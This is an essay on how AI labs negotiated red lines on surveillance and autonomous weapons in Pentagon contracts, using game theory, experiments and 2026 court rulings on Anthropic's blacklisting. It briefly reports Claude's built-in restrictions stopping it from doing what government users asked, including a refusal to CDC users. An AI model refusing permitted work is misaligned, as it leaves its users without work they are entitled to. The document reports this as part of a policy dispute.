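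Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described a harder case for a line on weapons to Pirate Wires. Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield, would operate partly from orbit and have about 90 seconds to hit a missile. Michael said people could not do this from space fast enough, so AI might have to tell warheads from decoys and choose the weapon.

*Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes the definition of a fully autonomous weapon from Amodei's refusal. An interceptor that chose its own target and fired would meet that definition, yet Michael said Anthropic was amenable to the idea. If so, the term "fully autonomous weapon" covered more than Anthropic actually ruled out, and a rival that signed a missile defence contract could be mistaken for a defector.

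OpenAI's clause would allow the interceptor if the department judged the level of human control appropriate. OpenAI maintains that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device. Astral Codex Ten replies that an AI in the cloud could steer a weapon remotely, as a human pilot steers a drone. Whether a cloud link would be fast enough for a 90-second interception depends on engineering, so the cloud-only limit might weaken as networks improve.

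### What the contract papers revealed

Outsiders saw more of the labs' Pentagon contracts on 8 September 2026, more than six months after OpenAI's deal. The Intercept and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, and later changes to them.

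The papers showed that all four labs had agreed to share information with the department while building prototypes for uses including "warfighting". An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February allows its engineers to work in combat commands. The government completely blacked out the amendment's "System Oversight" section, which might guarantee OpenAI's control of its filters or give the company much less than it claimed.

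The released Google and xAI papers contain no oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those labs' contracts for classified networks, so the omission isn't good evidence that they accepted weaker terms. Contract papers also can't show how the military used a model. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

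Rivals therefore need to know what a lab has agreed to allow, and the lab separately needs to know what its customer is doing. Since a lab defects by signing, rivals can learn much of what they need from the contract alone, if they can read the relevant clauses.

### How late discovery makes defection pay

Suppose the labs in the two-lab example face the same prisoner's dilemma in every period, and each signs once it learns that the other has. As with the safety clauses that let a lab follow its rival, refusal then depends on d, the weight a lab gives to the next period. If the rival finds out after one period, refusal lasts when

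d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (8 − 6) / (8 − 3) = 0.4.

If the breach stays hidden for k periods, the lab gets 8 in each of them, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 0.4.

| Periods before the rival finds out | Lowest weight at which refusal lasts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.89 |

A lab that values each year at 80% of the one before would therefore keep refusing if it expected discovery within four years. A lab that is short of cash and values next year only half as much as this one would keep refusing only if it expected discovery within about 16 months. A six-month wait for documents might therefore be tolerable. The larger problem is that the September papers left the disputed terms unclear, so the wait has not ended.

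Some breaches are never discovered. If a breach has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered in each period, the weight has to be at least 0.87. If it has no chance of being discovered, no weight below 1 is enough. The labs must also expect further contracts, because each lab would sign a contract it knew to be the last.

Secrecy weakens the assurance version of the example too. In that version, a lone signer loses 4 because staff and customers punish it, but they can do so only if they learn what it signed. If they learn this with probability m, the expected payoff from signing alone is 8 − 4m. At m = 0.75, the critical belief rises from 0.6 to 0.75. When m is 0.5 or lower, the expected payoff from signing alone is at least as high as the payoff from joint refusal, and a declaration no longer gives the lab a reason to refuse.

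The economist George Stigler studied the same problem among price-fixing companies in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). Each company gains by secretly cutting its price, and the others have to infer this from an unexpected loss of customers. Stigler thought collusion would often work against small buyers even where it failed against large ones, because a secret discount is more worthwhile for large buyers. He considered sealed bidding ideal for catching cheats when officials later open the bids in public, because everyone then sees each bidder's price and terms.

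The Pentagon, by contrast, is a single huge buyer that awards a few large AI contracts and keeps many of the terms secret. A lab that loses a contract can't conclude that its rival relaxed a red line, because the rival may have offered a better model or a lower price.

### Mistaking an innocent lab for a defector

Responding to every suspicion also has a drawback, which Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Companies in their model see the market price but not how much their rivals produce, so a low price may mean either cheating or weak demand. When the price falls below a set level, they all increase production for a fixed time and then return to the agreement. In equilibrium no company cheats, but they must still punish low prices, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

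One of the September documents shows how a false alarm might arise among labs. It contained a Pentagon request for a model with "minimal refusal rates", which would conflict with OpenAI's claim to control its own safeguards. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that another document, signed on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had accepted that version of the contract. A government lawyer confirmed that the text was final, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI said the text was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. None of the released papers was labelled a draft.

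A rival could not tell from this whether OpenAI had given in. Suppose each lab gives the next period a weight of 0.8, a real breach always raises an alarm after one period, and a false alarm occurs in one period out of ten when both labs refuse.

| Response to an alarm | Value of refusing, as a steady payoff per period | Does a breach pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign from then on | 5.1 | No |
| Sign for two periods, then refuse again | 5.6 | No |
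| Sign for one period, then refuse again | 5.8 | It breaks even |
| Ignore it | 6 | Yes |

The best response in the table is to punish for two periods and then forgive, because that is just long enough to make a breach unprofitable. Labs may not be able to follow that schedule, because a signed contract can run for years and a military that has built a model into its systems won't easily give it up. A more practical first step is to ask the suspected lab to produce the clause by a deadline, and to treat a refusal as more serious than a leaked page.

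### Drafting a line that others can check

A drafter can remove many false alarms by defining the forbidden act. "Mass surveillance" is a label, and people can apply it to different things without lying. A lab could instead publish a rule like this one:

> No customer may use our models to search or link the location, browsing or payment records of more than 100 people in the United States, however it obtained the records, unless a court has approved the search. We decide whether a use breaks this rule. On the first day of each quarter, we will state whether any contract permits such a use.

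The number is invented, but any number is easier to check than "mass". The phrase "however it obtained the records" covers purchased data, and the rule applies whether or not the customer intended to watch Americans. A precise rule also shows the customer how to stay just outside it, for example by searching 99 people at a time, so the limit should apply to a customer's total over a year. The drafter should also list exceptions. A rule on autonomous weapons that permits defence against incoming missiles is weaker than a complete ban, but rivals won't mistake a missile-defence contract for a breach.

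Small qualifiers need as much attention as definitions. The Decoder reports that in its talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon repeatedly added phrases such as "as appropriate" to its commitments and did not offer to remove them until the last day. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said words such as "unconstrained" were "designed to allow optionality for leadership".

The Pentagon will resist the sample rule because it lets the lab interpret the rule. Tillipman thinks officials accepted OpenAI's structure partly because it removed the risk that a supplier would disable a model during an operation. A lab could meet that concern by ruling on new kinds of use in advance and applying any later objection only to future operations. If the Pentagon still insists on interpreting the rule alone, the lab should say so publicly, because its red line then depends on the Pentagon's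 reading of the law.

Each lab should publish the full text of the restriction, its definitions, every amendment, and the clause that decides which term prevails in a conflict. OpenAI released its main clauses within a day of the deal, so labs can disclose terms without waiting for a lawsuit. When a lab publishes less, outsiders can ask all the labs the same narrow question. Senator Ron Wyden did this in March, when he asked Anthropic and three rivals whether they prohibited government customers from analysing commercial location and browsing data.

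The quarterly statement can alert rivals to a breach even when the contract is secret. After Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, Anthropic declared that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on either line. But rivals can't infer anything from a lab's silence after a one-off statement. A lab that has promised a statement every quarter must lie or fall silent within three months of signing a contract that crosses its line. A lie would do the lab more damage when the truth came out, and might give customers or investors grounds to sue.

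Some internet companies have used this method, known as a warrant canary, to signal secret government orders. They state regularly that they have received none, and drop the statement if they receive one. Reddit's statement disappeared from its transparency report in 2016, and its chief executive would not say why. Readers suspected an order but could not confirm it. Requiring a plain yes-or-no statement by a fixed date, with a few days' grace, makes an accidental omission less likely.

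An outside auditor can check more without publishing secrets. A lawyer with a security clearance could compare the signed contract with the public rule each quarter and report only whether they match. With more access, the auditor could also check that the filters are still running and count the requests they block. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 would need clearances to do this on classified networks. The Pentagon controls those clearances and could withdraw one after an unwelcome report. A lab can reduce that risk by keeping its restrictions in an unclassified part of the contract, which an auditor can read without the Pentagon's permission.

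## How a buyer breaks a united refusal

Clear wording and outside audits help labs trust each other, but a buyer can still change their incentives. It can reward one lab for signing, punish another for refusing, or choose the order in which it approaches them. The Pentagon was well placed to do all of this in February 2026, because one official, Emil Michael, handled the talks with Anthropic and the other major labs, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*.

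### Paying one lab to move the rest

*Naked Exclusion* (1991), by Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley, explains the basic method. A monopolist pays its customers to promise not to buy from anyone else. All the customers would be better off if a cheaper competitor entered the market, but the competitor has fixed costs and enters only if enough customers remain free. A customer who expects the others to sign therefore gains nothing by holding out, and may sign for very little. Earlier economists had thought that the monopolist could not afford to buy these promises, because the customers would all benefit from the competitor's entry. Economists call such an agreement a contract with externalities, because each signature also affects people who are not party to it.

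Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston added in 2000 that the monopolist doesn't need its customers to be pessimistic if it can offer them different terms. Suppose the monopolist would lose 450 if the competitor entered, and each of its two customers would gain 335. Compensating both customers would cost 670, more than the monopolist stands to lose. But the competitor needs both customers, so the monopolist can make a divide-and-conquer offer, paying one of them just over 335 and the other nothing.

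The Pentagon can use the same method, though it is a customer rather than a seller. In the assurance version of the two-lab example, a lone signer loses 4, which leaves it with 4, while joint refusal gives each lab 6. Suppose the Pentagon promises Lab A future work worth just over 2 if it signs. Signing now gives A just over 6 if B refuses and just over 5 if B signs. Refusing would give it 6 if B refuses and 0 if B signs, so A signs whatever it expects B to do. B can work this out. Its choice is then between 3 for signing and 0 for refusing, so it signs without being promised anything. Both labs end up with less than the 6 they would each have had by refusing together, since A gets just over 5 and B gets 3.

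Offering the same bonus to both labs would cost the Pentagon twice as much as offering it to one. With four labs, any one of which can supply everything the military needs, a single bonus of just over 2 still breaks the refusal, while equal bonuses would cost just over 8 in total. A smaller equal bonus can also work if the labs doubt each other. Each point offered to both raises the critical belief by 0.2, so with a bonus of 1, each lab must be 80% sure that the other will refuse.

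A threat can cost the buyer even less than a bonus, because the buyer pays nothing if the labs give in. If the Pentagon imposes a penalty of 3 on a lone refuser, S falls from 0 to −3 and the critical belief rises from 0.6 to 0.75. With three independent rivals, a lab would have to be about 91% sure that each would refuse. In the two-lab case, adding an equal bonus of 1 for each lab that gives in raises the critical belief to 0.875. The supply-chain risk designation was a real penalty of this kind.

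The Pentagon could also threaten to punish the labs if they all refused. A penalty of 3 would lower R to 3, below T, and signing would always be the better choice. But this threat is harder to believe, because carrying it out would damage every capable supplier at once. Punishing a lone refuser is easier when a rival has already agreed to replace it.

### Approaching the labs in turn

The buyer may not need to pay any bonus if it approaches the labs one at a time. Suppose it gives A an offer that expires today and makes clear that, if A refuses, it will offer B the bonus of just over 2. B would accept, leaving A with 0, so A signs without a bonus and gets 3. B then signs as well. The buyer pays nothing extra, although it has to be willing to pay B if A refuses. It could also make the contract worse by almost 3 for each lab, since each would still prefer it to 0.

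Genicot and Ray (2006), in *Contracts and externalities*, study a buyer facing several agents, each of whom does better outside a contract when more of the others are also outside. They rule out coordination failures, so the agents never give in simply because each expects the others to. The buyer still breaks the group by first making good offers to several agents at once, then approaching the rest one by one on much poorer terms, close to the worst they could get by holding out.

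If the buyer can keep returning to the same agent, the agents can sometimes hold out for a while. Genicot and Ray find that very patient agents can delay for a very long time, but they must eventually give in and never do as well as they would if everyone stayed free. Delay may still help labs if it gives Congress or a court time to act.

The order in which the buyer wins over the labs also matters. In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan ranks agents by a weight that reflects how strongly their payoffs respond to the group's choices. The buyer does best by winning them over in order of weight, lowest first. xAI's early acceptance fits this pattern if it cared less about the red lines than the other labs did, though it doesn't show that officials planned the order. Axios reported that the Pentagon did not see xAI's model, Grok, as a full alternative to Claude, so the next lab's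 signature was worth much more to the Pentagon.

### Experiments on unequal offers and talk

Real people hold out for larger payments than the theory predicts. *Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011) tested the theory on 198 students at the University of Copenhagen. In each group, a proposer offered payments to two receivers, who could not talk to each other. Each receiver earned 500 points if both refused. If either accepted, each earned 165 plus any payment they had accepted. The proposer earned 500 minus the payments if at least one receiver accepted, and 50 if neither did. Participants played 20 rounds, with new partners each time.

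| How the proposer made offers | Rounds in which at least one receiver accepted | Average total payment in those rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both, at once | 53% | 286 |
| Different offers allowed, at once | 59% | 254 |
| One after the other, first offer visible | 81% | 248 |
| One after the other, first offer hidden | 74% | 261 |

Being able to offer the two receivers different amounts did not significantly help proposers who had to make both offers at once. Approaching the receivers in turn did help, but proposers paid about 250 points instead of the 0 or 1 they should have paid in theory. First receivers almost never accepted 35 points or less. Successful proposers paid about 220 points on average when the first receiver accepted, and about 350 when the first refused and they had to win over the second. So a lab that turns down the first offer can make the buyer pay more, even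 if a rival later signs.

Proposers who could make different offers to the two receivers at the same time used a true divide-and-conquer offer only 27% of the time. They were probably right to avoid it, because it earned them 119 points on average, against 183 for other offers. Two moderate offers often worked because each receiver was unsure what the other would do. In the published version, *Naked exclusion in the lab* (2014), the theory fits the results much better once it assumes that people are more likely to accept larger payments.

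Past success may also strengthen resistance. In an earlier set of sessions, the same participants played with equal offers first. Approaching receivers in turn then helped the proposer only if the second receiver didn't know what the first had been offered. Boone and colleagues suggest that receivers' good results under equal offers had raised their expectations.

Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, used a similar game but let some receivers tell each other their intentions before deciding. When the proposer had to make equal offers, communication made the receivers more likely to hold out and led the proposer to make better offers. When the proposer could make unequal offers, it responded to communication with more divide-and-conquer offers and succeeded more often than under equal offers. Landeo and Spier also found that secret offers weakened the proposer.

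These results match the two-lab example. Talk can raise A's estimate of the chance that B will refuse, and this protects both labs while they are in an assurance game. Once a buyer offers A more than 2, that estimate no longer affects A's choice.

*Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* (Landeo, 2015) describes two further findings. Receivers accepted more often when a person made the offers than when a computer made the same pattern of offers, perhaps because they wanted to return a favour. When the experiment included a fourth player who would lose out if anyone signed, receivers signed less often if that player could write to them first. Statements by people whom the contract would put under surveillance might therefore strengthen a declaration, although a short message from a fellow student is very different from a public campaign.

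The number of labs may matter less than how many of them the buyer needs. Smith (2011) found in *An experimental study of exclusive contracts* that adding receivers had no significant effect when every receiver got the same offer. But proposers succeeded less often when they needed a larger share of the group to sign. Communication again helped the receivers. One defecting lab is therefore less likely to satisfy a military that insists on two suppliers for every task.

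Communication worked better against unequal treatment in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012). A leader could take 6 points from one of two responders, keep 2 and give 1 to the other responder, while the remaining 3 were lost. The leader failed only if both responders paid to resist. Across 42 sessions with 378 participants, leaders used this tactic at least half the time when the game was repeated without communication. They used it much less often when responders could exchange private messages.

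The message from the favoured responder, the one being bribed, mattered most. A victim always has a reason to resist, so it is more useful to learn whether the favoured responder will help. By this reasoning, a statement from the lab the buyer is courting should reassure its rivals more than another statement from the lab under threat.

Helping was risky, however. In the games where the leader kept attacking, the leader often turned on a favoured responder who had resisted. This happened in 8 of the 9 cases where that responder had resisted alone and in 10 of the 13 where both responders had resisted. When Cason and Mui hid which responder had resisted, favoured responders resisted significantly more often. A lab can't hide a refusal from its own customer, but its employees can sometimes stay anonymous.

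The small bribe probably explains why talk worked here but failed against unequal offers in Landeo and Spier's game. The responder stood to gain one point and the victim lost 6, so a responder who disliked the leader's behaviour gave up little by helping the victim. A lab that stands to gain years of classified work is under more pressure to accept.

### What each defence costs the buyer

The rules under which the buyer makes its offers determine how much it has to pay to be sure of both signatures.

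| Rule for the offers | Bonus needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One lab at a time, each offer expiring | None, if the buyer would pay B after a refusal by A | 0 |
| Shared deadline, terms may differ | Just over 2 to one lab | 2 |
| Shared deadline, equal terms | Just over 2 to each lab | 4 |
| Equal terms that stay open, signatures public | Just over 3 to each lab | 6 |

A shared deadline prevents the buyer from using one lab's answer to frighten the next. The Copenhagen results suggest this matters, since proposers succeeded in 59% of rounds when offers were simultaneous and in 74% to 81% when offers were made in turn. Labs that agreed on a date would run the antitrust risks of any joint plan. Each could instead announce on its own that it answers military offers only on a fixed day each quarter. Hegseth's Friday deadline had the opposite effect because it applied only to Anthropic.

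Equal terms help because the buyer must pay every lab what it pays the first. They help even more if the offer stays open. Lab A then doesn't need to sign out of fear, because it can still sign if B does. A also knows that if it signed first, B would follow and A would be left with 3 plus the bonus, so A won't sign first unless the bonus exceeds 3. This assumes that a lab can see whether its rival has signed and loses little by signing second.

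Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studies the effects of a rule that makes a buyer offer every agent the same contract. The effects depend on whether each agent becomes more or less eager to sign as others sign. In an assurance game, labs become more eager, so paying one lab a bonus can bring in the rest. In Chicken, they become less eager. The buyer gets one signature without paying a bonus, but can't use it to get a second.

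A buyer can also evade an equal-terms rule by paying the favoured lab through a separate contract. Disclosing offers would expose this, but disclosure can also help the buyer. *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2016) shows that divide-and-conquer fails if receivers can't see each other's offers, given certain assumptions about what they infer from an unexpected offer. If B would sign for little money because it believed the buyer had paid A, the buyer would no longer need to pay A. B knows this, so it has no reason to believe the buyer paid. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) extends the result to labour relations and the settlement of lawsuits.

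Publishing a real bonus would remove B's doubt and make it give in sooner. Publishing offers before anyone has accepted is still useful against bluffs, such as an official's confident prediction that the other labs are about to agree. The safest course is to demand equal terms and disclosure together, so that if B learns of a better offer, it has a claim to the same offer as well as a reason to worry.

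Compensating a lab for penalties doesn't protect it against a bonus offered to its rival. If a foundation pays a lone refuser 3 to cancel a penalty of 3, the critical belief returns to 0.6. But this doesn't stop A from taking a bonus of just over 2, because A isn't the lab being punished. To make B refuse even after A has signed, the foundation would have to pay B more than 6, with 3 to cancel the penalty and the rest to outweigh the value of signing. The government can also raise the penalty by issuing an order, while the foundation has to find more money to offset it.

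A lab can resist a bonus more easily if it would lose more by signing alone. The buyer has to pay the difference between R and T, which is 2 when a lone signer loses 4 and 4 when it loses 6. Every further customer or researcher who would leave a lab that signed alone raises the amount the buyer has to pay.

### OpenAI's request for equal terms

The evening before OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, Altman told staff in a memo that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was now "an issue for the whole industry". When OpenAI published its terms, it said it had asked the Pentagon to offer them to every AI company and to try to resolve the dispute. It also said it had told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

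One can read this as an attempt to stop the Pentagon from dividing the labs. OpenAI was asking the Pentagon to offer other labs terms as good as those it gave the first lab to sign, and to drop its punishment of the lab that had refused. If OpenAI's terms did protect the red lines, other labs could sign them without defecting, and the Pentagon would have gained nothing by playing the labs against each other.

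The timing counts against this reading. Equal terms make a joint refusal harder to break only if they apply before anyone signs. By the time OpenAI made its request public, it had already signed, which left its rivals choosing between payoffs of 3 and 0 instead of 6 and 4. An open offer then made it easy for them to follow. OpenAI hoped that Anthropic and other labs would consider the deal, and later that its added clauses would "help create a pathway for other labs". Whatever OpenAI intended, an offer like this makes signing look normal, so a lab that still refuses looks stubborn.

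OpenAI also said only that it had requested equal terms for every lab, and did not report that the Pentagon had agreed. It could have insisted before signing that the contract take effect only once every lab had the same written offer and no lab faced punishment for declining it. Even then, the red lines would have been protected only if the contract's terms protected them, and lawyers were soon disputing the wording.

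The Pentagon also planned a working group of leaders from the labs, cloud providers and its own staff, which OpenAI agreed to join. Such a group could help settle what the terms mean, but it is a poor place for labs to reassure each other that they will refuse. In Cason and Mui's theory, messages are safe to send because the leader can't see them, whereas the Pentagon would see what the labs said in this group.

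### A buyer that also governs

A company that wants its suppliers to give way has to spend its own money, and it loses business if it punishes them. Officials spend public money, and they can withhold permits, contracts or goodwill in areas unrelated to AI, much as the Trump administration did when it pressed law firms one at a time in 2025. They may also want a lab's agreement for reasons beyond the service it provides. Defence officials told Axios that their main objection was to a private company dictating how the government used AI. A buyer who wants to prevent that might pay more to break a red line than the contract is worth.

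The government can also compel labs to supply their models. If it used the Defense Production Act successfully, joint refusal would no longer keep the model from the military, so R would fall for every lab at once and the Pentagon would not need to divide them. But a lab acting under a legal order has not broken its promise in the way a volunteer has, and its staff and customers might not punish it. The lab could also challenge the order in court. It can prepare by stating in its declaration that it will comply only with a binding order and will disclose that the order exists if the law allows.

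Congress could help either the labs or the buyer. A ban on a disputed use would bind every lab, even without an agreement between them. If Congress authorised the use instead, contracts that allow any lawful use would then cover it, provided their terms follow the law as it changes, though OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons laws in force when it signed. A bill needs votes and usually a public argument, unlike a bonus offered in private.

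Finally, the government could build its own system, perhaps from an open-weight model. This would take time and require some of the same scarce researchers whose objections make a red line effective. But if building a usable system cost the equivalent of 1.5, officials would have no reason to offer A a bonus of 2. The surveillance could then go ahead even if both labs kept refusing.

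## What became of the red lines after 26 February 2026

By the evening of 26 February 2026, Anthropic had publicly refused the Pentagon's terms and xAI had reportedly accepted them. OpenAI and Google had not announced a decision, but both signed within about two months. Anthropic kept refusing, and the government excluded it from military work. Anthropic's two lawsuits against the exclusion had opposite results.

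### OpenAI's memo and contract

Altman's memo to OpenAI's staff that evening was the closest its leadership came to declaring a red line before signing. He wrote that OpenAI had long opposed using AI for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, and listed both among its "main red lines". Axios observed that if other leading companies such as Google followed, the Pentagon would find it much harder to replace Claude.

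In the same memo, Altman said that OpenAI would look for a deal to put its models on classified networks. He wanted the contract to cover every use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", and he gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples. A rival who read only the headlines would have thought that OpenAI was standing with Anthropic, and would have missed that OpenAI was negotiating and that it defined its limits partly by what the law forbade.

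Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, but at 3:47 p.m. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and ordered the supply-chain risk designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, reproduces their posts.

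OpenAI announced its contract within hours. Amodei dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that was later leaked to the press.

### The designation and its cost

After the announcement, Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with the labs, wrote a four-page justification for the designation, dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. But on the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

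More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited Anthropic's estimate, made to persuade a judge, that the full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

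The penalty against Anthropic was narrowed in court. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists several concessions by government lawyers. They conceded that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, and that the designation did not stop contractors from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation made under one of the two laws Hegseth had used.

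The designation under the other law remained in force. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend it. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

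Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's products. In April the company offered its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. News reports cited in Lin's order said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using it. The National Security Agency is part of the department that had called Anthropic a security risk. A lab with a weaker product could not have expected the same treatment after refusing.

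### Google's April contract

In April, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing classified work for the Pentagon. Google signed an any-lawful-use contract on the day the letter appeared. Contracts like this take more than a day to negotiate, so the letter probably came too late to affect the decision. The employees could not easily have sent it earlier, since many of Google's staff did not know about the contract.

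The department later made deals with other companies too. Each additional supplier reduced what one lab could achieve by refusing.

### Two rulings under two laws

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Both cases concerned the same dispute, but the two courts were applying differently worded laws.

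| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the penalty | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
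| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin based her finding of retaliation on officials' statements and the timing of their actions. Hegseth's post tied the punishment to Anthropic's rhetoric, and Michael's justification repeatedly cited the company's public statements as a reason to distrust it. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department had given the company a security clearance and praised its work. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and the punishment came a day after Amodei published his refusal. Lin also found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

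The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, saw a real risk. They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which had left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

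Lin's account makes both points look weaker. The government repeatedly cited one such refusal in her court. It involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department, before it acted, that Anthropic did not object to its tools being used in the operation.

The appeals judges disagreed mainly about the meaning of "supply chain risk". The 2018 act covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. The majority took "manipulate" to mean only skilful arrangement or control, so the supplier's motive did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that, on the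 majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department finds unreasonable would certainly count as a manipulator.

The neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously" favour Henderson's reading. The phrase "any person" supports the majority's view that the risk need not come from a foreign enemy, but it doesn't settle whether a supplier can sabotage a product by openly stating its terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling threatens ordinary commercial contracting. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court.

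On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government has also appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

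The two rulings imply different risks for a lab considering whether to declare a red line. If Lin is right, Anthropic's public criticism was a large part of why it was punished, and a lab that refused quietly might have lost only the contract. But a quiet refusal cannot become common knowledge, so labs would have to risk a larger penalty to reassure each other. If the majority is right, the department can exclude a lab for refusing the term, and keeping quiet offers little protection.

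### Whether a supplier may limit military use

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The accusation has a serious argument about democracy behind it. Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide what the military may do, but they don't elect the heads of AI companies. If Congress has left a use legal, a supplier that forbids it is replacing the public's decision with its own.

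The department also objected that calling Anthropic to ask for an exception to a red line could be unworkable in combat. Michael stated in court papers that the company's leaders had proposed such real-time calls in December 2025. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority worried about models "shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

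Anthropic's defenders can accept that the government decides what the military does. Amodei said so in his refusal and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On this view, a company that states its conditions openly has no veto, because the customer can buy elsewhere. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another vendor but objected to the penalties it added. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and 149 former judges supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

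The two sides are closer than Hegseth's language suggests. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, criticised Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He also filed a brief supporting the department, yet he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses once the military depends on its product. His objection is a good reason to settle the limits before a model is installed and to replace a supplier that won't accept the terms, but a weaker reason to cut that supplier off from other customers.

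People who think the punishment was wrong can still disagree about whether it violated the First Amendment. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) distinguishes punishing a company for what it says from punishing it for refusing to take part in something, which is not automatically an attack on speech. But Trump had called Anthropic a "WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth had complained of its "corporate virtue-signaling", and the post treats these remarks as near-admissions that the company's views were part of the reason for the punishment.

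A joint refusal strengthens the objection that labs are making decisions that belong to a democratic government. The military can buy from another lab if one refuses, but if every capable lab refuses, their executives have in practice decided what the military can do, at least until it builds its own system. The best reply is that Congress could still override them by holding a public debate and passing a law that requires labs to provide the service. Labs that say in advance that they will obey such a law can more credibly claim to be acting as suppliers rather than governing.

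### Why public positions did not stop the labs from signing

The signers of the February letter argued that the Pentagon could divide the labs only if none of them knew where the others stood. By Friday afternoon, every lab could read that Anthropic had refused, that xAI had accepted, and that OpenAI shared Anthropic's concerns but wanted a deal. Google's leaders had not announced a position. The labs knew more about each other than a week earlier, but much of what they knew gave them a reason to sign a deal with the Pentagon.

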